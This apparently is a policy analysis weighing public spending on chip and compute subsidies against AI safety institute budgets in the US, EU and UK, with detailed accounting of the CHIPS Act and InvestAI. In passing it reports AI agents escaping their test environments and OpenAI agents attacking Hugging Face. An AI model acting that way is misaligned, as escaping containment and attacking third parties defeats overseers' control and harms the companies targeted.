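# Safety and acceleration in national AI strategies: chip and compute subsidies beside AI safety institutes

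## What governments fund on each side, and what a conflict would mean

National AI strategies commonly include two kinds of public spending, one for acceleration and one for safety. Acceleration spending is meant to produce more chips, more computing power or faster use of AI, through measures such as a grant towards a chip factory or a state supercomputer that start-ups can use. Safety spending pays for testing AI systems for danger, research on making them safe, or enforcing safety rules. The United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all fund both. Whether the two conflict depends on what the money buys, and much of the acceleration money is spent, directly or indirectly, on a particular kind of chip.

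### Why AI needs chips and compute

To train an AI model, a developer's computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. Running the finished model also takes a large amount of arithmetic for every answer. In both cases, most of the arithmetic is multiplication and addition that many circuits can do at the same time, and AI chips are processors built for that. "Compute" means the processing power used to train and run models.

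Older or general-purpose chips can do the same work as leading-edge AI chips, but CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from a Georgetown University research centre, puts the cost at tens to thousands of times higher. Part of the difference comes from design and part from manufacturing. Leading-edge chips are made with the newest processes and have the smallest transistors, so they do more computation per dollar and per watt. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives release prices of $5,700 for Nvidia's 2016 flagship chip and $34,000 for its 2022 flagship, but the later chip does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. A developer limited to old chips therefore pays more for every experiment.

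A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time, and a project to build one needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. At the 2022 price, 100,000 chips cost $3.4 billion, not including buildings or electricity. Epoch AI found that chips and the computing time to run them make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies that give a breakdown.

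AI chips are expensive, and their supply depends on a few companies. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines used to etch the smallest features. Chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers expands, and leaders at most of the big AI companies say they want more chips than they can get. A government that pays for a fabrication plant may still have to import the memory and the machines.

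Compute also gives governments a way to influence AI that data and algorithms do not. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four reasons: large clusters of chips are easy to detect, their owners can shut users out, the amount of compute can be measured, and a small number of companies dominate key steps of the supply chain. Whoever allocates compute can influence which AI systems get built, when and by whom.

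### The instruments of acceleration

With a grant, the simplest form of support, the state pays part of the cost of a factory or research project and does not expect the money back. The subsidy in a cheap loan is harder to see because it consists of the interest the firm avoids. If the state lends $1 billion at 2% when a bank would have charged 6%, the firm saves $40 million a year. A tax credit lets a firm subtract a share of its investment from its tax bill. The legislature sets the rate, but the total cost depends on how much firms invest. The state can also take an equity stake by buying shares in a company. It may get that money back with a profit, and the purchase is a subsidy only to the extent that the state accepts worse terms than a private investor would.

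Governments favor different kinds of support. The OECD reports in *Industrial subsidies hit USD 108 billion and reshape global competition* (2026) that China relies heavily on below-market borrowing through state-linked banks, Europe prefers grants, and the United States, Japan and Korea tend to use tax concessions. Those findings cover industry in general, but support for chipmakers varies in a similar way. For *Measuring distortions in international markets*, the OECD examined 21 large semiconductor firms and found more than $50 billion of government support over 2014–18. Every firm received research support and investment incentives. Below-market debt and equity were particularly large, and most of that support was in one jurisdiction.

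The remaining two instruments are public compute and adoption funds, neither of which directly subsidises chip-makers. Public compute is computing power that a state pays for and allots to researchers or firms, usually through applications, as with the EU's "AI factories". *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), a study of EU funding for AI, reports that in 2018 the EU mostly regarded high-performance computing as a tool for science, but by 2026 it regarded compute as a factor of production whose scarcity threatened European competitiveness. Adoption funds pay for the use of AI. A large example is the American Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI in science, for which the White House announced more than $5 billion (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

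These subsidies differ greatly in how directly they affect frontier AI. A grant for a chip factory adds to supply only once the factory runs, and those chips may go to car and phone makers as much as to AI companies. An allotment of public compute reaches a named user within months, but is often far too small to train a frontier model. An adoption fund mainly raises demand for existing models. The amount spent is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to how much faster AI will advance.

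### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its current name. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that the Japanese, British and American institutes are all technical government bodies with a clear mandate concerning the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

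AI safety institutes mainly test models. A company agrees to give the institute access to a model, ideally before release. Staff then measure how well it performs tasks relevant to serious misuse, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping with a biological or chemical weapon. They report the results to the company, which decides how to respond. The American centre is part of NIST, the US standards agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

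Besides testing, the institutes research better evaluations and safeguards, draft standards, and cooperate with institutes abroad. They also advise their governments. In November 2026 the British institute wrote to the Prime Minister about the growing risks of AI. 10 Downing Street announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that he had asked the institute to publish the letter.

These bodies usually cannot block a release. Britain's institute cannot even insist on seeing a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it depends on the companies' goodwill, and that its early access lapsed for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House reportedly asked American developers to hold models back until US agencies had reviewed them. American testing is voluntary too. An executive order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days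 of government access to a new model but expressly does not authorise licensing or preclearance, as MeriTalk reports in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill introduced that November would make review compulsory. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from developers and penalise them under the AI Act.

Some critics think the institutes are too specialised, or doubt that they add much to the work of existing standards bodies. IAPS, the think tank that published the first-wave study, also notes a concern that the institutes' relations with industry, though productive, are close enough that they might affect their impartiality. An institute that needs a company's permission to run tests has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

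### How the two commitments came to sit side by side

The large Western chip laws slightly predate the AI safety institutes and were passed for other reasons. The CHIPS and Science Act became US law in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the EU's Chips Act followed in 2023. In a later legislative proposal, the European Commission (2026) attributed the EU act to dependence on outside suppliers, the lack of any mechanism for a supply crisis, and a wish to reverse industrial decline. AI became a main argument for chip subsidies only after these laws were passed, so much of what now counts as acceleration spending began as a way to guard against shortages.

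The safety side dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1–2 November 2023. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes that month. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* lists Japan, Canada and the EU (through its AI Office) next, followed by Korea and Singapore, which introduced theirs around the Seoul summit of May 2024. In November 2024, experts from nine countries and the EU were due to meet in San Francisco for the first meeting of an international network of institutes.

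The next summit, held in Paris on 10–11 February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a turn from safety to adoption and investment. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, presented a €200 billion programme, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion. Such totals are largely mobilised investment, meaning private money that a government expects its own money to attract. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the American vice president, JD Vance, told the delegates that the AI future "will be won by building". The official summit documents left out safety, though people still discussed it actively at side events. Within days, Britain removed the word "safety" from its institute's name.

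Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after a run of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, the heads of the leading AI companies publicly endorsed a slower pace. Britain has since promised its institute more money and wants a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit it will host in Manchester in November 2027. It has also kept its growth strategy, so its commitments to safety and growth now contrast more sharply than they did at Bletchley.

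### Four senses of conflict

"Conflict" can mean at least four things here, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The simplest kind of conflict is competition for resources. Governments have limited budgets, few people understand frontier models well enough to test them, and testers need some of the same chips as developers. Economists call it crowding out when one activity loses money, staff or equipment because another takes them. To show that a chip subsidy crowds out safety work, one would have to show that the safety body would have had more without the subsidy. A tiny safety budget beside a huge chip budget is not enough evidence. Competition may be most likely over staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the British institute pays less than the private sector, although it has still recruited well. Spending on compute can even help safety testing. According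 to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the state's new testing programme will run on Empire AI, a $500 million public-private computing partnership.

A second worry is that subsidies may speed up AI faster than safety work can follow. There is little doubt that safety work can fall behind. In late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved a cyber test that the British institute had expected to use for several months. It took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of usage, as TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. (The testers had a pre-release version with weaker safeguards than the public one.) The American think tank IFP judged the US government "largely unprepared" for an earlier jump in cyber capability the same year. But both cases concern models from private companies. Subsidies are to blame only if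 some of the investment behind those models would not have happened without public money, a condition called additionality.

Rivalry between states is a different mechanism, because it can operate even where each government would prefer caution. If a state believes that its rival will press ahead regardless, time spent on testing seems to put it behind, and the rival can reason in the same way. Both may then end up with less safety than either wanted. Subsidies matter here as signals as well as money, since one state sees the other's chip programme as proof that a race is on. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) records that the official American strategy is titled "Winning the Race", though a title is weak evidence of what a government will give up to win.

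Finally, promoting AI may weaken the safety body from within, even if that body is generously funded. A government that relies on AI for its growth plans may not welcome bad news from its own testers, and it appoints their managers and sets their tasks. CAISSI's tasks include both evaluating dangerous capabilities and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News in November 2026, reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

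### Three positions

On one view, the commitments conflict because a state that pays to speed up AI makes its own safety work harder and will favour speed when it has to choose.

The opposite view is that safety and acceleration support each other, because firms and citizens will adopt AI only if they can trust it. The British government took this view in October 2026, when it argued that the economic gains from AI depend on resilience to AI-enabled threats (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

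The third view is that public money is too small compared with private money to matter much either way, since companies would build frontier models at nearly the same speed without it. Even if this view is right about speed, a safety institute could still be losing its independence.

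## How to count what a state spends on each side

Published totals for AI investment differ widely, which makes it harder to judge whether public money is large enough to change the pace of AI. AI Watch, a monitoring project of the European Commission, estimated that the EU invested between €12.7 billion and €16 billion in AI in 2020. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025), an OECD paper prepared with the Commission, estimated €257 billion for 2023. AI Watch had found growth of at most 28% in the year to 2020, and three more years at that rate would have brought €16 billion to only about €34 billion, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in method. Both estimates start from national accounts, which do not record AI separately, so the result depends heavily on what share of, say, all software spending the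 researchers count as AI.

The international standard for national accounts first recognised AI as an asset in its 2025 edition, and Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates on that basis by 2029 or 2030. Until then, anyone comparing a state's spending on acceleration and safety has to go through the programmes one by one.

### Fix the boundary

The first choice is which governments to include. Central budgets are easier to find and check, but they understate spending in countries where provinces, states or cities pay a large share. Warso and Keseru, whose study the think tank Open Future published in June 2026, counted only EU-level public money and acknowledge that leaving out national budgets is a limitation. Adding national budgets can lead to double counting, because EU governments can pay for AI computing centres out of EU recovery funds, and the same euro can then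 appear as both an EU transfer and national spending. Counting each euro only at the level that pays the final recipient avoids this. Both sides of the comparison also need to cover the same levels of government, so a total that includes a US state's contribution to a chip factory should include New York's programme for testing AI models.

The next choice is whether to count subsidies for all chips or only for AI chips. A chip programme such as the American CHIPS Act also supports plants that make ordinary chips, and its budget lines rarely show which chips will end up in AI systems. The total for all chips is easy to verify, but much of it has little to do with AI. Counting only AI chips fits the question better but requires guessing their share of the spending. The safest approach is to give both totals, as an upper and a lower bound.

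Even after these choices, AI spending is hard to identify. Fewer than half of EU member states have a dedicated budget for their AI strategy, according to the European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report*, and most pay for AI through wider digital programmes. The EU's own AI spending is also hard to trace. In 2024 its external auditor, the European Court of Auditors, recommended tagging AI support by the same criteria across all EU spending. The Commission refused, citing cost and burden, and the member states backed it. According to Warso and Keseru, one programme has a budget line called "Artificial Intelligence", but the codes for regional funds have no AI category, and the European Investment Bank's project database offers only a keyword search. Some investment funds carry several tags at once, so a careless total could count a whole fund as AI spending when AI is only one of four areas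 it invests in.

Definitions also change over time. Projects once listed under "machine learning" or "computer vision" are now simply labelled AI, so a rising total may partly reflect relabelling. Fonteneau and colleagues add that some totals cover only research while others include military AI. Military AI is best listed separately, because governments disclose so little about it that including it makes countries harder to compare.

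### Record the stage and the payer

A politician announces a sum, the legislature appropriates it, an agency awards it by contract and the treasury disburses it. Appropriations show what a legislature was willing to pay for. Awards are a better guide to what firms are planning, since a company may order equipment once it has a signed contract. Disbursements are the figure to use for effects on AI so far, because only disbursed money can have already paid for anything.

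Fonteneau and colleagues found that commonly cited spending figures mix actual expenditure with soft commitments, budget allocations and multi-year political plans. Warso and Keseru found the same mixture in the EU, and also found that existing funds had been given new names. In 2018 the Commission aimed to spend at least €1 billion a year on AI in 2021–27, mainly from its research programme, Horizon Europe, and its technology programme, Digital Europe. In April 2026 it presented €1 billion from the same two programmes as a milestone of a new strategy.

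Comparing figures from different stages of spending inflates the acceleration side. A safety institute spends much of its budget within the year, on salaries and running costs. A chip or computing programme can take many years, and its best-known figure is usually the amount announced rather than the amount spent.

The next step is to separate public money from mobilised investment, which can be much larger. For the second round of the European Tech Champions Initiative, a public fund that invests in other investment funds, the EU's public lending group has committed €1.25 billion of its own money. The fund has a target of a further €15 billion, and its backers project up to €80 billion in total investment once other investors join in. That projection is 64 times the committed sum, and AI is only one of the sectors the fund supports.

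Only public money matters for questions about budgets. There is a case for also including private money when asking how much a state speeds up AI development, because a privately owned data centre can train the same models as a public one. However, only private investment that would not have happened without state support should count, and announcements do not report that amount. Mobilised investment should therefore have its own column and never be added to the public total.

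### Convert the instruments and spread the years

A grant counts at face value, while a below-market loan counts at today's value of the interest it saves. The loan in the earlier example, $1 billion at 2% instead of 6%, saves the firm $40 million a year. If the firm repays the whole sum after ten years, those savings are worth about $294 million today, discounted at 6%, so the loan is equivalent to a grant of that size.

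A loan guarantee costs the state the expected payout minus any fee. If one guaranteed loan in ten fails and the lender recovers half the money, €1 billion of guarantees costs the state about €50 million before fees. The cost of an equity stake is whatever the state paid above what a private investor would have paid. The cost of a tax credit is the revenue the treasury gives up, which officials can only estimate until firms file their returns.

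The main total should use converted cost, with face value beside it. Countries favour different instruments, as the OECD found in its work on industrial subsidies, so face value is a poor basis for comparing them. It makes a state that lends look far more generous than one that gives grants, while counting only grants leaves out nearly all of the lender's support. Face value is still useful because it is often public, whereas the conversion needs an assumed market rate. It can also be a better guide to effects, since a firm that no bank would lend to gains far more from a state loan than the saving on interest.

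The records may not allow a full conversion. The European Investment Bank lends to commercial banks, which lend on to smaller companies, and it discloses the banks but not the companies. Its sister fund for riskier investments names the companies its equity programme reached but not the amounts.

Multi-year totals also need converting to annual figures. Dividing a total evenly across the years is transparent and usually good enough, but a payment schedule is better where one exists, because spending on a factory tends to be concentrated in the construction years. Comparisons that skip this step can mislead. The EU's 2018 ambition for AI was to reach €20 billion by the end of 2020 and then sustain €20 billion a year for a decade. Its 2025 target of €200 billion covers five years, according to Science|Business, so it comes to €40 billion a year. That is double the earlier annual figure, though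 Warso and Keseru call the new target a tenfold increase.

### Assign each item to a side

One could sort items by stated purpose, by recipient or by what the money pays for. Stated purpose is unreliable. The Commission describes its planned AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, as a partnership for developing "trustworthy AI", so they would count as safety spending. Sorting by recipient is quick, but it fails for bodies such as the American testing centre, which must also defend American industry against foreign regulation. Sorting by what the money pays for takes longer but gives the most defensible result. Some items will fit both sides or neither, and listing them in a third column is more honest than forcing a split.

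The cost of public compute can be split between safety and acceleration by computing time. If safety researchers receive 5% of the hours on a machine that costs €200 million, €10 million counts as safety spending. If the operator publishes no usage records, the full cost counts as acceleration spending, with a note that the safety figure may be too low. If the researchers paid for their hours with a public grant, the safety total includes either the hours or that part of the grant, but not both.

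How to count cyber defence spending depends on the activity. Measuring how well a model can break into computers is safety spending. Buying AI tools to protect government networks is adoption, which counts as acceleration. Ordinary network security is neither, since a government would need it even without advanced AI. Ministers often announce these together, and any spending that can't be separated goes in the third column.

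Export-control enforcement here means stopping AI chips from reaching rival states. Supporters may defend it as a way to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands or to preserve a national lead. The officials it pays for do not test AI, make models safer, or add to chip output at home. This spending therefore belongs on its own line in the third column, so that a reader who regards it as safety spending can add it to the safety total.

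The cost of enforcing AI law counts as safety spending when the rules concern dangerous systems. If the same office also promotes AI, its staff costs need to be split by task. Companies' compliance costs stay out of the safety total for the same reason that private investment stays out of the acceleration total. Spending is a worse measure of effect for enforcement than for any other item, because a legal power to demand information from a developer costs little to hold.

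### InvestAI's €200 billion, taken apart

The €200 billion headline figure from the Paris summit of February 2025 came from the InvestAI initiative. Industry had pledged €150 billion of it, and von der Leyen said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* that InvestAI "can top up by EUR 50 billion".

| Part of the total | Amount | Who would pay | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
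| Industry pledge | €150 billion | Private investors, over five years | Conditional pledge |
| InvestAI top-up | €50 billion | Existing EU programmes, probably also member states | Announcement |
| Gigafactory fund, within the top-up | €20 billion | EU budget and other partners | Announcement |
| Firm EU money for gigafactories | About €1 billion | EU budget | Commitment |

None of the €150 billion is public money, so none of it belongs in a count of public spending. Investors may also have planned to spend it anyway. The pledge comes to €30 billion a year over five years, while the OECD paper's estimates imply that private AI investment in the EU was already about €188 billion in 2023. Investors could honour the pledge without changing their plans if it defines AI investment as broadly as those estimates do. Warso (2026), in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, also asks whether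 the capital was coming anyway, and notes that venture investors put about $17.5 billion into AI companies in Europe in 2025, up from a little over $10 billion the year before. The pledge also had conditions. The investors wanted simpler rules, and the participating firms asked for a two-year pause in parts of the EU's AI Act. These conditions would not appear in a spending table, although they could affect safety more than the money does.

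The remaining €50 billion is harder to classify. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the initial funding comes from the existing programmes Horizon Europe, Digital Europe and InvestEU. InvestEU provides guarantees, so it costs the budget less than the investment it supports. The €20 billion gigafactory fund would use EU money to reduce the risk for other partners, which suggests that part of the €20 billion would come from them.

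Probably almost none of the EU's share of this is new public money in the strict sense. Warso explains that the Commission, on its own, can only move money between purposes within its seven-year budget. The current budget runs to the end of 2027.

A looser test is how much money the EU has newly directed to AI. Warso and Keseru identify €4.12 billion of the €200 billion as legally committed, under a 2026 regulation on EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body. But that figure is a ceiling for everything EuroHPC does, and the 2021 version already allowed €3.08 billion. The increase is €1.04 billion, close to the roughly €1 billion that Open Future's *Steering AI Investment* gives as the only firm EU commitment at the time of the gigafactory tender in July 2026. That was around 0.5% of the headline figure, about 17 months after the speech. Open Future expects member states to match the EU's contribution,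 but some were still completing their budget procedures in November.

The EU spends more than €1 billion on AI. Its research and technology programmes were paying for AI before the Paris summit. A full count includes that spending under the programmes' own names, but counting it again as InvestAI would be a mistake.

Reuters' *EU's AI push to get 50 billion euro boost* (2025) opens by describing Europe investing "an additional 50 billion euros", which presents an aim as spending and old programmes as new money. Someone adding up figures from such reports could count the €20 billion gigafactory fund twice, because the €50 billion already includes it. They might also add €10 billion for the smaller "AI factories", which the Commission's announcement calls public investment by the EU and member states. But Warso and Keseru found that a figure of up to €10 billion for the factories and supercomputers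 also includes contributions from private partners.

The quickest check is the verb, since "mobilise", "unlock" and "top up" all describe money that someone else may have to provide or that the state may already have promised. It also helps to check whether the announcement says who pays, over what period and from which budget line. The InvestAI announcement named three EU programmes but gave no amount for any of them, so readers could already tell in February 2025 that the €50 billion had not yet been budgeted.

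## United States: large chip subsidies and a small testing centre

NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, handles both the main US chip subsidy and the testing of frontier models. Its offices oversee $50 billion of CHIPS Act money, which covers several years and all kinds of chips. Commerce has so far paid out only part of it. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2026 for NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI.

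### Chip money, from appropriation to payment

The CHIPS Act of 2022 appropriated $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, traced both sums in *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026).

| Stage | Factories | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriated | $39 billion | $11 billion |
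| Awards still standing in mid-July 2026 | $31.7 billion | About $1.1 billion |
| Paid out | $13.1 billion by April 2026 | $0.5 billion by dates between December 2025 and July 2026 |

In 2024 Congress reserved $3.5 billion of the $39 billion for Secure Enclave, a project to supply advanced chips to the military and intelligence agencies. By 15 July 2026, Commerce had awarded 89% of the remaining $35.5 billion to 24 companies for 49 projects.

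GAO's report gives three totals for these awards. The July figure, $31.7 billion, is the best one for awards. It is higher than the April figure of $31.2 billion because Commerce later added seven projects worth about $0.5 billion. The report's summary page gives $31.5 billion without explanation. Payments are best compared with the April total, because GAO also counted payments in April.

The newest awards have little to do with AI. USA Rare Earth won $277 million for mining, metals and magnets, Bosch won $225 million for power semiconductors, and Crucible Metals won $210 million for a refinery. The older, much larger awards are more relevant to AI, since roughly four-fifths of that money was for leading-edge logic and memory chips.

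Commerce normally pays a company only after it proves that it has reached a milestone, such as finishing a building or installing equipment. By April 2026 it had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42% of the awards, but $7.865 billion of that went to Intel on special terms. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion of the $23.3 billion promised to them, or 22%. Most of any effect the factory programme has on chip supply is therefore still to come.

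Three companies also have loans with a total face value of $6.8 billion. Congress allowed Commerce to use $6 billion of the appropriation to support up to $75 billion in loans and guarantees, which implies an expected cost of 8 cents for each dollar lent. At that rate, the loans cost the federal government around $540 million, so they add little to the total.

### How Intel's grant became a shareholding

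In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel about $7.9 billion for its factories. The company was also due about $3 billion through the Secure Enclave program. After returning to the presidency, Donald Trump told Congress in March 2025 to get rid of the CHIPS Act. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, began renegotiating the awards.

Under its August 2025 deal with Intel, the government agreed to release $5.7 billion of the factory award promptly, along with $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, in return for 9.9% of the company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Commerce dropped the remaining milestones and treated all six projects as complete, reasoning that Intel had already spent as much as the award was worth. This is why Intel accounts for so much of the money paid out so far.

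The shares were worth $8.9 billion at the time, the same amount the government released for them, so Intel's money was hardly a subsidy. The grant element of the $31.7 billion therefore falls to around $26 billion. That figure may be slightly too low, because Intel also gained from faster payment and fewer obligations, which nobody has valued. The swap looks worse for Intel, which gave up a tenth of the company for money it could have earned by meeting its milestones.

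By mid-July 2026 the stake was worth $44.6 billion, a paper gain of nearly $36 billion. That is more than all the factory awards together, but it doesn't mean the programme has paid for itself. The gain depended on Intel's share price after the deal, which doesn't affect whether the stake was an investment or whether the grants to other companies were subsidies. Intel warned in a regulatory filing that the courts, Congress or the administration could void the arrangement.

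Intel's chief financial officer said the conversion was meant to deter the company from selling its manufacturing business. If Intel's share of that business falls below 51%, the government can buy a further 5% of the company at $20 a share. Critics saw a risk of favouritism and political interference.

Commerce has since made equity a regular but not universal part of its offers. GlobalFoundries, for example, said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it. USA Rare Earth gave the government shares worth $277 million in return for $277 million of direct funding, and warrants (rights to buy more shares) worth about $302 million in return for a $1.3 billion loan. The 2024 awards were mostly grants, while several from 2026 are closer to purchases, so adding them together at face value makes the later programme look more generous than it is.

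### Research money, cancelled and offered again

Commerce cancelled $7.8 billion of research awards, including $7.4 billion for Natcast, a non-profit set up to run a national semiconductor research centre. In August 2025 Commerce told Natcast that its award was void, because the Department of Justice had concluded that Commerce broke federal law when it established Natcast. Natcast laid off its entire staff the next month. Commerce later ended a $100 million award for chip packaging and a $285 million award for an institute working on virtual models of chip production. Officials said the institute did not fit the administration's priorities.

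Commerce has spent $506.8 million of the $11 billion, about 5%. NIST's laboratories used $347.3 million of that on problems such as measuring features below a chip's surface, and $64.1 million went to winding up Natcast's leases and other commitments.

The appropriation still stands, so Commerce is now making other awards with the cancelled money. By July it had signed three, worth $900 million in total. The largest gives the company SandboxAQ $500 million to find new chip-making materials with AI. Commerce has also announced preliminary awards of about $2 billion for quantum computing and $874 million for the compute supply chain. GAO found no explanation of how the new awards fit the research programmes the law requires, and it estimated the delay to the national research centre at two years or more. This part of the CHIPS Act has probably done very little to speed up AI so far.

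### The tax credit

The CHIPS Act also created a tax credit for chipmakers worth 25% of qualifying investment. A July 2025 budget law raised the credit to 35% for buildings and equipment that enter service after 2025.

To qualify for the credit, a firm has to begin construction by 31 December 2026, but it could still claim the credit on machines it installs years later. The deadline also encourages firms to start building early, perhaps before they know how much demand there will be. Congress may extend it. Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026) lists an extension among the tax measures with support from both parties that could pass at the end of the year.

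Samsung planned to invest $37 billion in Texas, and its grant of about $4.7 billion covers 12.8% of that, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the whole investment qualified for the credit, the credit would be worth $9.3 billion at the old rate and $13 billion at the new one, roughly two to three times the grant.

If the same proportions held for the whole programme, the $31.7 billion of awards would accompany roughly $250 billion of investment, and the credit would cost between $62 billion and $87 billion. This crude estimate could be too high, because some of the spending will not qualify. It could also be too low, because firms without an award can claim the credit, and because TSMC and Micron have raised their planned investment so much that their awards cover less than 4% of it. Even the lower figure is about twice the awards, so the credit is probably a much larger subsidy.

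Commerce took the expected credit into account when it set the awards, so without the credit some grants might have been bigger.

### Computing power and AI for science

Outside the chip programmes, the largest announced sum is the Genesis Mission's $5 billion for AI in science. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented it to a House committee in July 2026. The mission had no budget when Trump launched it in November 2025. It is meant to connect federal supercomputers, laboratories and datasets through one AI platform and double the productivity of American research within a decade.

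Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. NSF would face the heaviest cut, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion under the president's request, and expects that it could then fund 7% of proposals, down from 18%. These figures come from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), which also puts NSF's planned spending on AI research at $655.2 million, less than in 2025. The $5 billion therefore looks like money redirected mainly from other science.

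It is also only an announcement, and Congress may refuse the cuts that would free the money. It has begun to do so for NASA, for which the House Appropriations Committee approved $24.4 billion against a request of $18.8 billion, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. Congress has voted much smaller sums for this kind of work. The budget law of July 2025 gave the Department of Energy $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI systems. It also gave the National Nuclear Security Administration $115 million for national security work with AI, which is best listed with military AI.

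Public compute for researchers is even more modest. The National AI Research Resource, which has run as a pilot since 2024, gives researchers and students computing power, data and software. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to make it permanent, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, feared that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only inside large companies. He also said the resource would help people develop "safe and trustworthy AI", though that depends on who gets the computing hours.

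NSF separately requested $81.5 million for 2027 to continue building a large scientific computing facility led from Texas. Even if NSF spent all of it on Nvidia's 2022 flagship chips, it could buy about 2,400, far too few to train a frontier model.

Many of these programmes cite the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. A presidential plan cannot appropriate money, so it adds nothing to the spending total. But it affects how agencies justify their funding requests. NIST, for example, used it to argue for a larger testing centre.

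### The testing centre's budget

For 2026, Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI work, including $10 million for the testing centre. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, gave this breakdown in a letter to House appropriators, co-signed by universities, companies and other groups. The remaining $45 million pays for AI research and measurement science elsewhere in NIST, some of which would count as safety spending under a broad definition.

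The centre had also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (CAISI was the centre's name at the time). Its budget therefore stayed flat while the models it tests improved greatly.

The administration has requested an increase in funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The House Science Committee puts the new total at $27 million, apparently because it leaves out a routine adjustment of just under $1 million. The starting figure of $11 million is also slightly above what Congress specified, but these differences are small compared with the increase.

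About $11 million of the extra money would be spent on evaluating American and foreign AI systems for their capabilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. Another $5 million would fund research and published evaluations of frontier models, and is also meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". The $11 million is clearly safety spending. The $5 million is harder to classify, because testing a model for political slant does not show whether it is dangerous.

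NIST justified the whole increase as a way to speed up innovation and spread American AI abroad, in line with the Action Plan. Most of the increase would still pay for testing, so that part counts as safety spending.

The request would also fund 34 new AI posts at NIST. The $17 million increase comes to $500,000 a post, so much of it must be for something other than salaries, such as computing time or contractors. Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre could use more resources, and that people able to test these models can easily earn more in the private sector. He hoped to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty".

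To make room in its budget for the increase, NIST proposed to cut its quantum work by $28 million and its biotechnology work by $19 million in the same year. These cuts are evidence that AI competes with other research for funds. The CHIPS Act money comes from a separate appropriation, and nothing suggests that the testing centre would have received it otherwise.

Obernolte also sponsored a bill that would give the centre a permanent basis in law. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the administration requested, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The House Science Committee backed the bill unanimously in June. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman and its senior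 Democrat favoured a higher figure.

In July Obernolte said again that the right amount would be close to $100 million a year, citing OpenAI's disclosure that week that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His figure deserves some weight because he wrote the bill and belongs to the president's party, but it is his judgement about a growing workload, not a costed plan. He also tried to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, and withdrew that amendment too.

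Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan had meanwhile drafted a wider framework that would have put both the centre and the research computing programme into law and overridden many state AI laws. Their cooperation has since weakened. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was rewriting another of their bills, the FRONTIER Act, in November and might go ahead without him.

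### Why the increase for 2027 has not arrived

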